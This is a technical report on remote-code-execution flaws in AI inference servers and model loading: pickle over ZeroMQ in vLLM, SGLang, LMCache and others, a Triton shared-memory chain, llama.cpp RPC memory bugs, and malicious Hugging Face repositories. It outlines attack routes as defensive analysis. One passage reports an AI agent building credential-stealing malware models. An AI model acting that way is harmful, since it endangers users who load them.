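Meta released its fix on October 10, 2024, eleven days after Oligo's report. Meta's own record, published on GCVE, also lists pickle as the cause. The new version sends JSON and checks it with Pydantic, a library that compares incoming data with declared types. The receiving program builds its own object from the message's fields, such as a request number and a list of tokens, so the message can't specify a function to run. If a field has the wrong type, the program rejects the message.

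Modular switched to msgpack, a compact binary format that carries roughly the same kinds of data as JSON. NVD's *CVE-2025-60455 Detail* lists as affected only servers that had turned on the experimental option. Oligo dates this case to June 2025, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-60455* (2025) gives November 18 as the publication date, so operators who relied on CVE records heard about it about five months later.

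NVIDIA kept pickle and added HMAC, a method of signing messages with a shared secret key. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key. Before unpickling the message, the receiver recomputes the tag and discards the message if the two tags differ. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting tensorrt-llm package, versions [,0.18.2)* (2025) locates the original flaw in one class, ZeroMqQueue. NVIDIA's developers later extended the keys to more internal channels in two changes on GitHub. One creates a random 32-byte key and passes it to the workers, and the other also restricts which Python modules a message may load. HMAC blocks messages from outsiders who lack the key, but it gives less protection once an attacker controls a process that holds the key, because that process can sign malicious messages to the others.

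vLLM's maintainers decided not to repair the old engine. Their advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), explains that V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, that a fix would be "fairly invasive" and that they didn't expect many people to use the affected setup. They advised anyone who did to keep the machines on a secure network. Oligo's list describes the flaw as fixed by the move to V1, but people who still needed V0 got no patch. The record gives 0.10.0 as the first unaffected version, so current releases are safe from this flaw.

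The attack on vLLM was also harder than the one on Llama Stack. NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* explains that the vulnerable secondary machines connected out to the primary, so an attacker had to take over the primary or redirect traffic on the local network.

### Why dependency scanners miss copied code

Dependency scanners match packages by name and version. OSV's record for the vLLM flaw lists the PyPI package "vllm" and 32 affected versions. A machine running SGLang has a package called "sglang" with its own version numbers, so the scanner finds no match even if a file inside contains vLLM's code. A person reading the file would see the comment about its origin, but the scanner doesn't read it.

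The scanner would also find pyzmq on the same machine, but there is no vulnerable version of pyzmq to report because recv_pyobj works as documented. The mistake is in the program that uses it on an open socket.

Version matching can miss unsafe code even in the original project. CVE-2024-11041, published in March 2025, concerns unpickling in vLLM's message queue, and its references cite the same source file as those of CVE-2025-30165. OSV's *GHSA-5vqr-wprc-cpp7* (2025) lists 0.6.2 as the last affected version, while the record for the later CVE lists versions through 0.9.2. A scanner using only the earlier record would not have flagged version 0.6.3, although the file still unpickled data from the network.

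A new release can replace a flawed dependency, but a copied file keeps its flaw until somebody edits it. vLLM responded to CVE-2025-30165 by switching to another engine, which was of little use to the projects that had copied the file because it gave them no small patch to apply.

Developers can find these flaws by searching their source for calls that unpickle data and checking where the data comes from. Orca Security, a cloud security company, counted more than 20 calls to `pickle.loads` in SGLang. Some calls found this way will be harmless, since a program may unpickle only files it wrote itself. A team that copies a file can also record the original project and commit, then follow that project's security advisories. Oligo instead recommends monitoring running programs for unpickling that leads to suspicious behaviour, and sells a product that does this. Such monitoring works wherever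 the code came from, but it reacts only once an attack is under way.

### SGLang adds new sockets, then a filter

SGLang's developers repeated the pattern in new code. On November 5, 2025, the same month as Oligo's report, they added an image-generation component that listened for pickled messages on all network interfaces. Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found this flaw in February 2026, along with a similar socket in SGLang's disaggregation code. The flaws, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, each have a severity score of 9.8. Both features are optional, so a default server for text models was not vulnerable to either.

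CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, tried to contact SGLang's maintainers that month and got no answer. Its researcher Christopher Cullen drafted a patch that bound the image component's socket to the local machine and used msgpack for messages. To keep older components working, the patch fell back to pickle when it could not read a message as msgpack. Stepansky noted that an attacker could still reach the unsafe code by sending a pickle. The patch therefore relied on the local binding to stop remote attacks.

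In March the contributor zwang86 (2026) took a different approach in *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989*, which first proposed a filter that would read pickled messages but block dangerous functions. In a benchmark, the filter added 300 to 500 nanoseconds per message, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer. But the reviewer kpham-sgl wrote that attackers could get around the filter no matter how tightly the developers controlled its lists. Leitschuh had made the same objection to SnakeYAML's proposed list of forbidden classes.

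The two then discussed better fixes. kpham-sgl preferred HMAC, as in TensorRT-LLM, because the existing messages could stay as they were. zwang86 preferred msgpack because it rules out running code, though it can't carry PyTorch tensors (the arrays that hold a model's data) without extra conversion, which might have to be written separately for each component. They left the decision for later. The change that SGLang merged on March 27 applied the filter only to CVE-2026-3989, a flaw in a debugging script that loads saved crash files, and left both network flaws unfixed.

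More vulnerabilities emerged in July 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) describes another unauthenticated ZeroMQ socket, this one in an optional backup feature, and gives the flaw a score of 9.1. CERT/CC reported that no patch was available and that the maintainers had not responded. On July 30 CERT/CC published six more SGLang vulnerabilities. One of them, CVE-2026-15969, let attackers bypass the filter's list of blocked functions, which confirmed kpham-sgl's view of the filter.

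By then SGLang's maintainers had started moving to msgpack, but SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC, the setting that selects pickle for messages between processes, was still on by default. CERT/CC advises operators to turn it off and keep the server away from untrusted networks. According to SGLang's *Environment Variables*, version 1.0 won't start if a variable defined in its settings file has an invalid value, so a mistyped "false" should produce an error. An empty value counts as unset, which would leave the default in place.

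NVIDIA's filtering was also flawed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24233* (2026) describes a vulnerability with a severity score of 8.4 in the restricted unpickler that TensorRT-LLM uses for model weights.

### LightLLM and other cases in 2026

ModelTC, the group behind the model server LightLLM, received a warning about recv_pyobj long before LightLLM's 2026 CVEs. According to a later report on GitHub, a project collaborator replied that the developers would try to fix the problem soon, but the issue was still open 11 months later. A partial fix in July 2025 changed one file and left other unpickling code alone. In November another researcher complained publicly that a private security report had gone unanswered for over a month.

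VulnCheck's *LightLLM <= 1.1.0 PD Mode Unsafe Deserialization RCE* covers the first of the new flaws, CVE-2026-26220 (severity score 9.3). When prefill and decode ran on separate machines, LightLLM's coordinating server unpickled messages from anyone who connected.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026), published on September 14, reports the same mistake in LightLLM's configuration server. The flaw affects all versions through 1.2.0 and also scores 9.3. The server unpickled the first message from any client without requiring a login. Both flaws involve WebSockets, a web protocol for two-way connections, so neither is ShadowMQ in the narrow sense. Developers who searched LightLLM only for ZeroMQ or recv_pyobj would have missed them.

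Other model servers had the ZeroMQ version of this flaw. A misplaced type check left LMDeploy vulnerable from release 0.9.2 until 0.16.0, but only with disaggregation enabled. NVIDIA found an unsafe ZeroMQ channel in TensorRT-LLM's image-generation server. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24220* (2026) rates its severity at 6.4, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24220* lists it as fixed in 1.4.0rc0. Message signing, added to the original queue in 2025, had not protected this newer feature. Developers have to secure each new channel separately unless the project gives them a safe messaging function to use everywhere.

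Adding protection to an existing system is also easy to get wrong. *Fix unsafe pickle deserialization in gRPC PolicyServer (CVE-2026-26210)* (Chocapikk, 2026) proposed a repair for KTransformers, another inference project that sends pickled messages over ZeroMQ. An automated review found that the two processes would each generate their own random key and so reject each other's messages. It also found that an early version used JSON, which could not represent the scheduler's objects. The revised proposal combined HMAC, a local binding and a list of permitted types. For the cached data, it used safetensors, a format that stores arrays without executable code.

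### Were these sockets private?

Developers counter that they designed these channels for private networks. vLLM's *Security* documentation states that communication between machines is "insecure by default" and that operators must isolate it. It adds that PyTorch's distributed communication system omits authorization for performance reasons. In the SGLang discussion, the reviewer ShangmingCai argued that companies typically run inference in a guarded data centre and that the flaws were less severe than their CVE records suggested.

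The severity scores reflect this disagreement.

| Flaw | Lower rating | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | 6.3, from Meta | 9.8, from Snyk |
| vLLM's message queue | 8.0, for CVE-2025-30165 | 9.8, for CVE-2024-11041 |
| TensorRT-LLM | 8.8, from NVIDIA | 9.3, according to Oligo |
| Max Serve | 8.4, from INCIBE | "Critical", from GitHub's database |

Both vLLM scores rate the damage from a successful attack as severe. The 8.0 is based on an attacker who is already on a neighbouring network and has some privileges, while the 9.8 is based on an attack that anyone on the network can carry out. For TorchServe, by contrast, the raters agreed about access but disagreed about damage. NVIDIA's 8.8 is likewise based on an attacker with local access. Oligo attributes the 9.3 to NVD, but the NVD data reproduced in GCVE (2025) contains only NVIDIA's score and marks NVD's own analysis as pending.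 OSV's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability* (2025) labels the Max Serve flaw "critical".

The lower scores are easiest to justify for vLLM's CVE-2025-30165, because an attacker could not simply connect to the vulnerable machines. There is also little sign of attacks. Orca knew of no exploitation of the SGLang flaws it found when it published them. In May 2026 the EPSS estimate for the TensorRT-LLM flaw was 0.6%, far below the estimate for TorchServe's download flaw.

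But several servers exposed channels that were meant to be private to the network. SGLang's image component ignored its own setting for which address to listen on. LightLLM's coordinating server refused to start if the operator bound it to the local machine. OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) describes how vLLM's integration with Mooncake, a system for moving KV caches between machines, listened for pickled ZeroMQ messages on all network interfaces. That flaw scored 9.8, and vLLM fixed it in version 0.8.5.

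In another vLLM case, an operator could follow the instructions and still be exposed. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, vLLM let operators specify a private address for cache transfers, but the underlying PyTorch component listened on every interface anyway. PyTorch's developers called this intentional, according to GitLab, so vLLM added a workaround that forces the component to use the chosen address.

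A socket that only broadcasts can also be a security risk. In CVE-2025-30202, vLLM's primary machine broadcast internal messages to anyone who connected. OSV's *Data exposure via ZeroMQ on multi-node vLLM deployment* gives the maintainers' view that the data was of no use to an attacker, while Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202* warns that it could reveal users' queries.

Oligo Security also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet by searching for the bytes that begin every ZeroMQ connection. Those bytes identify the library but not the program using it, and ZeroMQ has many uses besides AI. Oligo wrote that some of the sockets clearly belonged to working inference servers, but didn't say how many. The search is good evidence that operators sometimes expose ZeroMQ by accident, but it doesn't show how many vulnerable model servers are online.

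A private network also offers little protection once an attacker gets inside. According to vLLM's advisory, someone who takes over the primary machine could use the V0 flaw to take over the rest. The lower scores are reasonable for operators who have actually isolated their machines, but those scores don't justify continuing to unpickle unsigned messages.

A firewall is more reliable than the server's address settings. vLLM's documentation recommends blocking every incoming connection except those to the API server's port, and allowing only trusted machines to reach the internal ports. This applies even to a server on a single machine, because PyTorch may still open a port on all interfaces.

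## Plugins and add-ons: Triton's Python backend and LMCache

Several of the pickle flaws in SGLang, LMDeploy and vLLM affected only servers where the operator had turned on an optional feature. Model servers have many such features, including plugins that run a particular kind of model and separate programs that store intermediate results or spread the work over more machines. The separate programs usually open their own ports. A plugin can receive data from strangers even if it doesn't open a port, because the server passes their requests to it.

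In 2025, researchers found a way to take over NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server through its Python backend plugin. In 2026, the vLLM cache LMCache and an optional part of llama.cpp each let outsiders run code through a network port that a default installation does not open.

### How Triton's Python backend shares memory

Triton can serve models from PyTorch, TensorFlow and other frameworks side by side. It uses plugins called backends, each of which runs one kind of model. If a company has a fraud detector in TensorFlow and a translator in PyTorch, Triton sends each request to the backend for the requested model.

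Triton's Python backend runs models written in Python. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes its two parts: a C++ component that takes requests from Triton, and a separate process, the stub, that loads and runs the model's code. The two exchange data through shared memory, a region of RAM that more than one process can open. For example, the C++ component can write a photo there for the stub to read, which is faster than sending it through a socket. The region also holds the control data the two parts use to coordinate, including a message queue.

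On Linux, a shared memory region has a name and appears as a file in /dev/shm. The name of the backend's region is a fixed prefix followed by 32 hexadecimal digits that differ each time, far too many for an attacker to guess. The region's privacy depended on keeping that name secret.

### From an error message to the backend's private memory

Triton also has a documented shared-memory feature for its clients. A program on the same machine can create a memory region, put an image in it and give Triton the region's name. Triton then reads the image from that region and writes the result to a shared region, so the program doesn't have to send large arrays over the network.

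Wiz's researchers found that an oversized request could make the Python backend fail while enlarging its own shared-memory region. The error message returned to the client contained the region's full name. The name alone is of little use to a remote attacker, who can't open files in the server's /dev/shm.

An attacker could, however, get Triton to open the Python backend's private shared-memory region for them. Triton's client interface accepted the name of any existing region without checking whether the region belonged to a client or to Triton itself. An attacker could therefore register the private region and then send ordinary inference requests that used it for input, which made Triton read the private data, or for output, which made Triton overwrite that data.

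Wiz outlined two routes from there to remote code execution but withheld the details. No step of the attack required an account. An attacker could change pointers (stored memory addresses) in some of the region's structures to make the backend read or write outside the region. An attacker could also put forged messages into the queue between the C++ component and the stub.

NVIDIA assigned the chain three identifiers, CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334. OSV (2025) describes the first as an out-of-bounds write in the Python backend, meaning the program writes outside the memory set aside for the data. Its severity rating comes to 9.8.

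A reviewer could easily have approved each half of this chain separately. The error message helps an engineer work out why a request failed, and the client interface worked as documented. But the backend relied on the region's name staying secret, while the main server let any client that knew the name use the region. A reviewer would have had to read both components together to notice the problem.

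### Which Triton servers inherited the flaw

Wiz chose to study the Python backend partly because other backends depend on it. A model configured for a different backend may still use the Python backend for part of a request. An operator who had never deployed a model written in Python could therefore have been running the vulnerable code, and could not have found this out by checking which backend the model's settings named.

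Wiz reported the chain on May 15, 2025, and NVIDIA acknowledged it the next day. NVIDIA released patches and a security bulletin on August 4, 81 days after the report, and Wiz published its description the same day. The public CVE record appeared on August 6, so scanners that relied on it were two days behind. Neither Wiz nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server* reported any attacks using the chain.

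Wiz advises operators to upgrade both Triton and the Python backend to version 25.07, which contains the fix. This matters to anyone who builds the two separately, because upgrading only the server leaves the fix incomplete.

A proxy in front of Triton could have blocked outside calls to the shared-memory interface. Clients on other machines would have lost nothing, since they can't create a shared-memory region on the server. Closing a port was a practical defence for TorchServe's management interface, but it would not have been practical here because the oversized request and the later inference requests are the sort of traffic a model server is meant to receive.

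### LMCache moves the cache into its own process

GPU memory is limited, so a model server soon has to discard old entries from its KV cache. LMCache copies them to ordinary memory or disk and brings them back when a later request needs them. If ten employees ask questions about the same long contract, the model has to process the contract only once, and the other nine requests can reuse the stored results. The project's paper, *LMCache* (2025), reports that vLLM reaches up to 15 times the throughput with the cache on work such as document analysis, which gives operators a strong reason to install it.

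LMCache began as a library inside the vLLM process, so a vLLM crash could erase the cache. In the newer multiprocess mode, it runs as a separate server. According to LMCache's *Overview*, this lets several vLLM instances on one machine share a cache and prevents a cache fault from bringing down the inference engine. LMCache's *Legacy (In-Process Mode)* calls the original mode deprecated and directs new users to the separate server.

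The original mode opened no port for cache requests, which was one security advantage. A separate server has to listen for its vLLM workers, and LMCache's did so over ZeroMQ, normally on port 5555.

Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Understanding LMCache MP Mode Transfer Paths* that, on an NVIDIA GPU, the worker sends a handle instead of the cached data. The handle is a small reference that lets LMCache open the same GPU memory from its own process. A wrapper object bundles the handle with a description of the data, such as its shape and number format. LMCache then copies the data into its own storage and, to return it, writes directly into vLLM's GPU memory.

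The separation keeps a crash in LMCache from taking vLLM down, but this arrangement lets an attacker who controls the LMCache process access the memory where vLLM keeps intermediate results from users' prompts.

### A pickle inside a MessagePack message

LMCache's workers and server exchanged messages in MessagePack, or msgpack, the format that Modular had adopted to replace pickle. MessagePack lets developers define extension types for anything beyond plain data. An extension type consists of a type number and raw bytes, and the receiving program determines what the bytes mean. A calendar program might reserve one type for dates.

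LMCache's developers used an extension type containing pickled bytes for the wrapper objects. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), which is based on the published security advisory, the server passed those bytes to `pickle.loads` without requiring credentials. This vulnerability, CVE-2026-105192, allowed a sender to run code with a single message.

The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that the server checked each message's type too late, after it had already unpickled data while reading the message's arguments. LMDeploy had a similarly misplaced check.

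The flaw shows that replacing pickle with msgpack is sound advice only if no extension type uses pickle. A reviewer who checked only LMCache's message format would have missed the flaw, because msgpack itself is safe. Finding it required reading the code that handled the extension types or searching the whole project for unpickling calls, a search that ShadowMQ had already given developers reason to run.

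LMCache also used pickle in a second place. In June 2026, about four months before the disclosure, Chen and Lin described a fallback for machines without NVIDIA GPUs in a guide for new contributors. The worker pickled the cached data itself, and the server unpickled what came through the socket. They compare the fallback's speed with that of shared memory, which makes one copy of the data instead of four, but do not warn about who might connect. JFrog, the security company that reported CVE-2026-105192, found the flaw in the wrapper for GPU handles, so avoiding the fallback would not have protected anyone.

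### Which LMCache servers were exposed

Yuval Moravchick of JFrog found the flaw, and JFrog published it on October 7, 2026. It affects versions 0.3.9 (released in October 2025) through 0.5.5 and release candidates of 0.5.6.

An attacker on another machine could exploit the flaw only if LMCache was running in multiprocess mode and listening on an address the attacker could reach. The default address was localhost. JFrog states that its severity score of 9.8 is for a server that an operator has bound to a routable address, which makes the score easier to apply than most of those in the ShadowMQ cases.

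Operators had a reason to change the address, since machines that share a cache have to reach one another. Others may have opened the port without deciding to, because they copied LMCache's own example file for Kubernetes, which started the server on every network interface.

On the official container images, the LMCache process ran as root. A container normally restricts what root can do to the host, but the Docker instructions in LMCache's *Deployment Guide* loosen those restrictions by giving the container the host's network and shared memory, which vLLM and LMCache use to find each other and exchange GPU handles. An attacker inside such a container could connect to services that listen only on the host's 127.0.0.1 and look through other programs' regions in /dev/shm. LMCache now has an isolated IPC option that removes the need for a common /dev/shm, but so far it works only with vLLM.

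LMCache also had an administrative web server on port 8080. Unlike port 5555, this port listened on every interface by default in version 0.5.5, according to The Hacker News. An older LMCache documentation page shows that the server could clear the cache and display the system's internal state. An operator who had confirmed that port 5555 was private could still have had port 8080 open.

On October 6, the day before JFrog's announcement, a GitHub user filed six more reports about LMCache, alleging that outsiders could read other customers' cached data and that several network services ran commands without a login. The reports are weak evidence for now because they all came from one account and the maintainers had not confirmed any of them when The Hacker News wrote about them. However, one concerns the administrative port, whose default the developers had already changed in the 0.5.6 release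 candidates.

An add-on can also expose a flaw in the main server. Before version 0.30.0, released on September 22, 2026, one request with a malformed "cache salt" could crash vLLM if it used the connector for LMCache's multiprocess mode. The salt is a value that keeps different users' cached data apart. The attacker didn't need access to LMCache's ports, since the request went through vLLM's normal interface. The flaw, CVE-2026-105756, has a severity score of 6.5 and doesn't allow code execution.

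### The fix in LMCache 0.5.6

JFrog published the flaw before a fixed version existed, so it could only advise operators to keep the port on the local machine or a trusted cluster network. By October 16, nine days later, OffSeq listed version 0.5.6 as the fix.

The new version replaces the pickled wrapper with a MessagePack description that may contain only permitted types. The developers also changed the container images to run without root and the example deployments to listen on localhost. Any one of these changes would have reduced the damage from the original flaw, and together they should make future mistakes in the message code harder to exploit.

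According to LMCache's *Request Transport*, the server now rejects the old pickled descriptions, so operators have to upgrade the workers and the server together, which is a nuisance on a large cluster. This is still a better choice than CERT/CC's draft patch for SGLang, which avoided the problem by continuing to accept pickle, so attackers could still reach the unsafe code.

Authentication is still optional. An operator can now give the server a list of accepted API keys, but a server without keys accepts everyone. Both the keys and the data cross the network unencrypted unless the operator adds an encrypted tunnel. An attacker who reaches the port of an upgraded server that has no keys set can no longer run code by sending a pickled wrapper, but can still call the server's ordinary operations, including the one that clears the cache.

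LMCache has since made gRPC its default for requests and plans to remove ZeroMQ from that role. Developers using gRPC declare the fields of every message in advance, which makes it harder to send an unexpected object. A client from version 0.5.7 or earlier that connects to a new server with default settings waits five minutes and then reports that the server isn't running, so LMCache advises upgrading the inference engines first.

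LMCache's documentation only partly matches the safer defaults. The Kubernetes example in the deployment guide now listens on 127.0.0.1, and the guide points this out. The reference page for the `lmcache server` command still opens with an example that listens on 0.0.0.0.

### llama.cpp's RPC server

llama.cpp is an open-source engine, written in C and C++, that many people use to run models on their own laptops and servers. It has an optional RPC server for models that don't fit on one machine. (RPC stands for remote procedure call, in which one program asks another machine to carry out a function.) Someone with two desktop computers could put half of a model on each, with the main program sending instructions to the RPC server on the second.

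Some of these instructions copy data between memory locations. Before copying, the RPC server is supposed to check that the destination lies inside the memory it has set aside. Faisal (2026) reports in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that the server skipped this check when the destination was a tensor with no elements. An attacker could then write elsewhere in the program's memory to crash the server or run code on it. The server listens on port 50052 and has no login.

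CVE-2026-137567 is a memory-safety flaw in C++ code, where developers have to get each memory check right themselves. Removing every unpickling call from a project would not fix it.

The flaw affects builds b11450 through b12657. The developers released the fix in build b12658 on November 24, 2026, two days before the security company VulnCheck published the details. Faisal gives a severity score of 9.8, and ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives 9.3 under the newer version of the scoring system. Neither reports a known public exploit, and Faisal adds that nobody had reported an attack.

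The same component had produced serious flaws before.

| Flaw in the RPC server | Cause | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-34159 | The server skipped its memory checks when one field of a tensor was zero | b8492 |
| CVE-2026-39909 | The server reused memory that it had already released | b8585 |
| CVE-2026-78147 | The server did not validate a tensor's operation fields | No fix listed |
| CVE-2026-137567 | The server skipped a check for tensors with no elements | b12658 |

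NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes the first of these, which closely resembles the November flaw because in both, a value of zero made the program skip a check. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) notes that the fix for CVE-2026-34159 rejected only that one bad value and left other fields unvalidated. GitHub automatically closed the issue reporting this because nobody had responded. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) shows that VulnCheck reserved CVE-2026-39909 in April but didn't publish the record until August 21, so a scanner could not have matched it for most of the summer.

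llama.cpp's maintainers had been candid about the risk. Their documentation calls the RPC server a proof of concept that is "fragile and insecure" and tells users never to run it on an open network. That is far better than TorchServe's manual, which gave the wrong address for its management port. But the warning leaves operators with few options. The RPC server exists to accept connections from other machines, so binding it to localhost defeats its purpose, and it has no password to turn on. Everything depends on the network around it. An intruder who has taken over any machine on that network can connect to port 50052 as easily as the legitimate client.

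People who had never started the RPC server were not vulnerable to CVE-2026-137567, but they still had reason to update in November. Another flaw, CVE-2026-137057, let anyone who could reach llama.cpp's main server make it hang and use up its memory. The developers fixed it in build b12604.

### Listing the components and their ports

An operator can find out what a server exposes by listing both its running components and its open ports. The port list alone would miss Triton's Python backend, which receives untrusted data through Triton's own ports.

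| Component | Signs that it is running | Usual ports |
|---|---|---|
| Triton's Python backend | A stub process, and a region in /dev/shm whose name begins with `triton_python_backend_shm_region` | None of its own |
| LMCache | An `lmcache server` process, and a vLLM setting that names `LMCacheMPConnector` | 5555 for requests, 8080 for administration, 9090 for metrics |
| llama.cpp's RPC server | An `rpc-server` process | 50052 |

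The vLLM setting is `--kv-transfer-config`, as LMCache's *Quick Start* shows. The best place to read it is the running process, because the operator may not have written it. Dynamo, NVIDIA's system for running inference across many GPUs, fills in the LMCache connector automatically for some deployments. LMCache can load further plugins, so its start command belongs on the list too, especially the `--server-module` option and any option giving the location of runtime plugins.

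The standard Linux tool `ss` can list every listening socket with its address and the process that opened it. A container usually has its own network, so the operator has to run the check inside each container as well as on the host. The operator should be able to justify every entry that shows 0.0.0.0.

Searching for known port numbers is less reliable. The Docker example in LMCache's deployment guide uses 6555 instead of 5555. LMCache servers that share caches with one another also open a control port, whose number the operating system picks at startup unless the operator sets it. A firewall that blocks everything except an approved list works well here, because the sharing will fail until someone allows it.

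The settings may not match what the program does, as OSV recorded for vLLM's cache transfers. Trying to connect from a second machine on the same network can quickly reveal a mismatch and show whether the firewall rules work.

Both lists go out of date with each upgrade. Between versions 0.5.5 and 0.5.6, LMCache's administrative server went from listening on every interface to listening only locally, and a later release changed the protocol on the request port. Operators who record each component's version next to its name can check new advisories against the list. They need to follow each project's advisories separately, since upgrading vLLM does not fix a separate LMCache server, and a scanner that reads only Python packages will miss an old build of llama.cpp.

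## Model files that run code when a server loads them

A downloaded model is a dependency too, though it isn't on a server's list of packages. Loading a model that a stranger uploaded to Hugging Face can run the stranger's code, depending on which files the model contains.

The attacks on TorchServe and LMCache required a connection to the server. The operator downloads a malicious model, so a firewall that blocks incoming connections does not stop it.

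### Three ways a model can run code

A model repository is the folder that holds a model on Hugging Face. Each of the three routes uses a different part of it: the weights, any Python code supplied with them, or the settings file (config.json).

Pickled weights are the oldest route for this attack. Loading a pickle can call any Python function, so an attacker can add a harmful call to a working model. The weights still load, and the model answers questions normally afterwards.

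In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded the file formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten dates over about two years. On the last date, in March 2025, 44.9% of 16,661 repositories contained a pickled model. Repositories that offered models only in pickle format had more than 400 million downloads a month in total and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded. The 44.9% share may have changed since then, but monthly downloads of pickled models were still rising when the study ended.

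The second route is Python code in the repository. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, includes code for the common architectures. A research group that invents a new kind of layer can publish its own Python files with the model, so that people can use it before the library supports it. An entry in config.json called `auto_map` links the model to those files. Transformers is supposed to run them only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true, and vLLM has a matching option. (TorchServe ran the handler in every model archive without asking.)

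Turning the setting on gives the repository's code the same access as any other program the user runs. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that JFrog found in November. A new account published what looked like a tuned version of Llama 3.2, with Python files that stole credentials from anyone who loaded it with remote code allowed. An AI agent had built the model, and 14 seconds after the upload the agent ran the malware on its own machine and leaked its own API key and database password.

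Five hours later, the same account published a second malicious model, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The model had no weights, so a scanner that looks for dangerous pickles would have had nothing to examine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

The third route is the configuration file. Most entries in config.json are plain data, such as the number of layers. An entry becomes dangerous when a library uses it to decide what code to load, as SnakeYAML did with YAML tags.

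### A configuration entry that chose the code

CVE-2026-4372, a flaw of this third kind in Transformers, became public on May 24, 2026. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, describes it in *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*.

Attention relates each token in a text to the others, and the Transformers library can use any of several implementations of it, which differ mainly in speed. In March 2025 Hugging Face let users download further implementations, called kernels, from repositories on its site. If the attention setting looked like the name of a repository, Transformers downloaded that repository and imported it as a Python package, which ran the code in it.

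The user was meant to choose the kernel, but a model's author could choose it through config.json. When Transformers read that file, it copied every entry onto its own configuration object, including entries for private fields that only the library should set. One of those fields held the attention setting, so Transformers would run the kernel the author chose even with `trust_remote_code` off.

Hugging Face's developers had partly foreseen the problem. The library removed the private field when it saved a configuration. When it read one, it ignored the public version of the field but did not remove the private one.

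Version 5.3.0 of Transformers fixed the flaw with two changes. It ignores that private field and a similar one in downloaded configurations, and it requires `trust_remote_code` for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official kernel collection. The second change is the stronger protection because it applies at the step that runs the code, regardless of how the kernel's name was set. The first blocks only two specific fields, and Pluto Security would prefer a list of permitted fields, for the reason Leitschuh gave in the SnakeYAML dispute.

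| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 29, 2025 | Transformers 4.56.0 introduces the vulnerable code |
| February 23, 2026 | Pluto Security reports the flaw through huntr, a bug bounty site |
| Late February 2026 | huntr's automated triage closes the report as a duplicate of an unrelated one, and Pluto turns to Hugging Face directly |
| March 4, 2026 | Hugging Face releases version 5.3.0 |
| May 24, 2026 | The CVE record becomes public |

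Hugging Face released the fix quickly, nine days after the report, but operators had little reason to upgrade quickly. The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" among several kernel fixes and gave no severity, and vulnerability scanners had no CVE to match for another 81 days. By Pluto's count of PyPI downloads, the fixed versions were not downloaded more than the vulnerable ones until April 5. Almost three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

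Pluto also counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions during the six months before the fix. That number greatly overstates the danger, because the flaw works only on machines that also have an optional package named kernels, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Automated builds download the same package repeatedly, so neither figure is a count of machines. Pluto responds, plausibly, that kernels is most common on GPU servers, where the valuable credentials are. A victim also had to load a malicious model, and Pluto reports no attack that used the flaw.

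OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, but Pluto found that versions before 4.56.0 lack the dangerous code. Pluto proposed a severity score of 9.6, which Hugging Face reduced to 7.8. Operators can check for past exposure by searching their downloaded config.json files for the private field `_attn_implementation_internal`, which should not appear in a file from the internet.

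### Servers that ignored the operator's refusal

vLLM had three flaws that made it run code from a model repository after the operator had refused.

In the first vulnerability, CVE-2025-66448, one repository's config.json could point to Python code in a second repository. According to GitLab, vLLM fetched and ran that code even with `trust_remote_code` set to false. An operator who read every file in the first repository would have found no malicious code, only a reference to the second.

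Debian's *CVE-2026-22807* describes the second flaw. While choosing a model class, vLLM loaded the repository's Python code without checking the setting. This happened at startup, before the server accepted requests, so a password on the API would not have prevented it. The flaw affected versions from 0.10.1 onward and was fixed in 0.14.0.

The third remained in vLLM until version 0.18.0. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026), two of vLLM's model files hardcoded `trust_remote_code=True` when loading a model's sub-components, so the operator's own setting had no effect there. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) rates the severity at 8.8. In March 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knew of no exploitation, according to its assessment in the MITRE record.

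Lutra Security's *Hardcoded trust_remote_code=True in vllm-project/vllm Bypasses User Security Control* (2026) identifies the two files as those for the NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5 models and calls the flaw an incomplete fix of the earlier two. Operators who upgraded to 0.14.0 to fix the second flaw were still exposed if they loaded a malicious repository that used either architecture. Lutra's record came out two months after the first record, under a different number, CVE-2026-4944. Both seem to describe the same mistake, so a scanner may report it twice.

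Hugging Face's own libraries had similar flaws. In Transformers 5.2.0, the code for LightGlue models read the value of `trust_remote_code` from the model's config.json and used it instead of the user's setting. An attacker could thus grant the permission that the user had withheld. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026) gives this flaw a severity score of 9.6, classing it as a network attack. CVE-2026-4372 is much the same for the victim, since loading a malicious model is enough to trigger either flaw, but it was scored 7.8 as a local attack.

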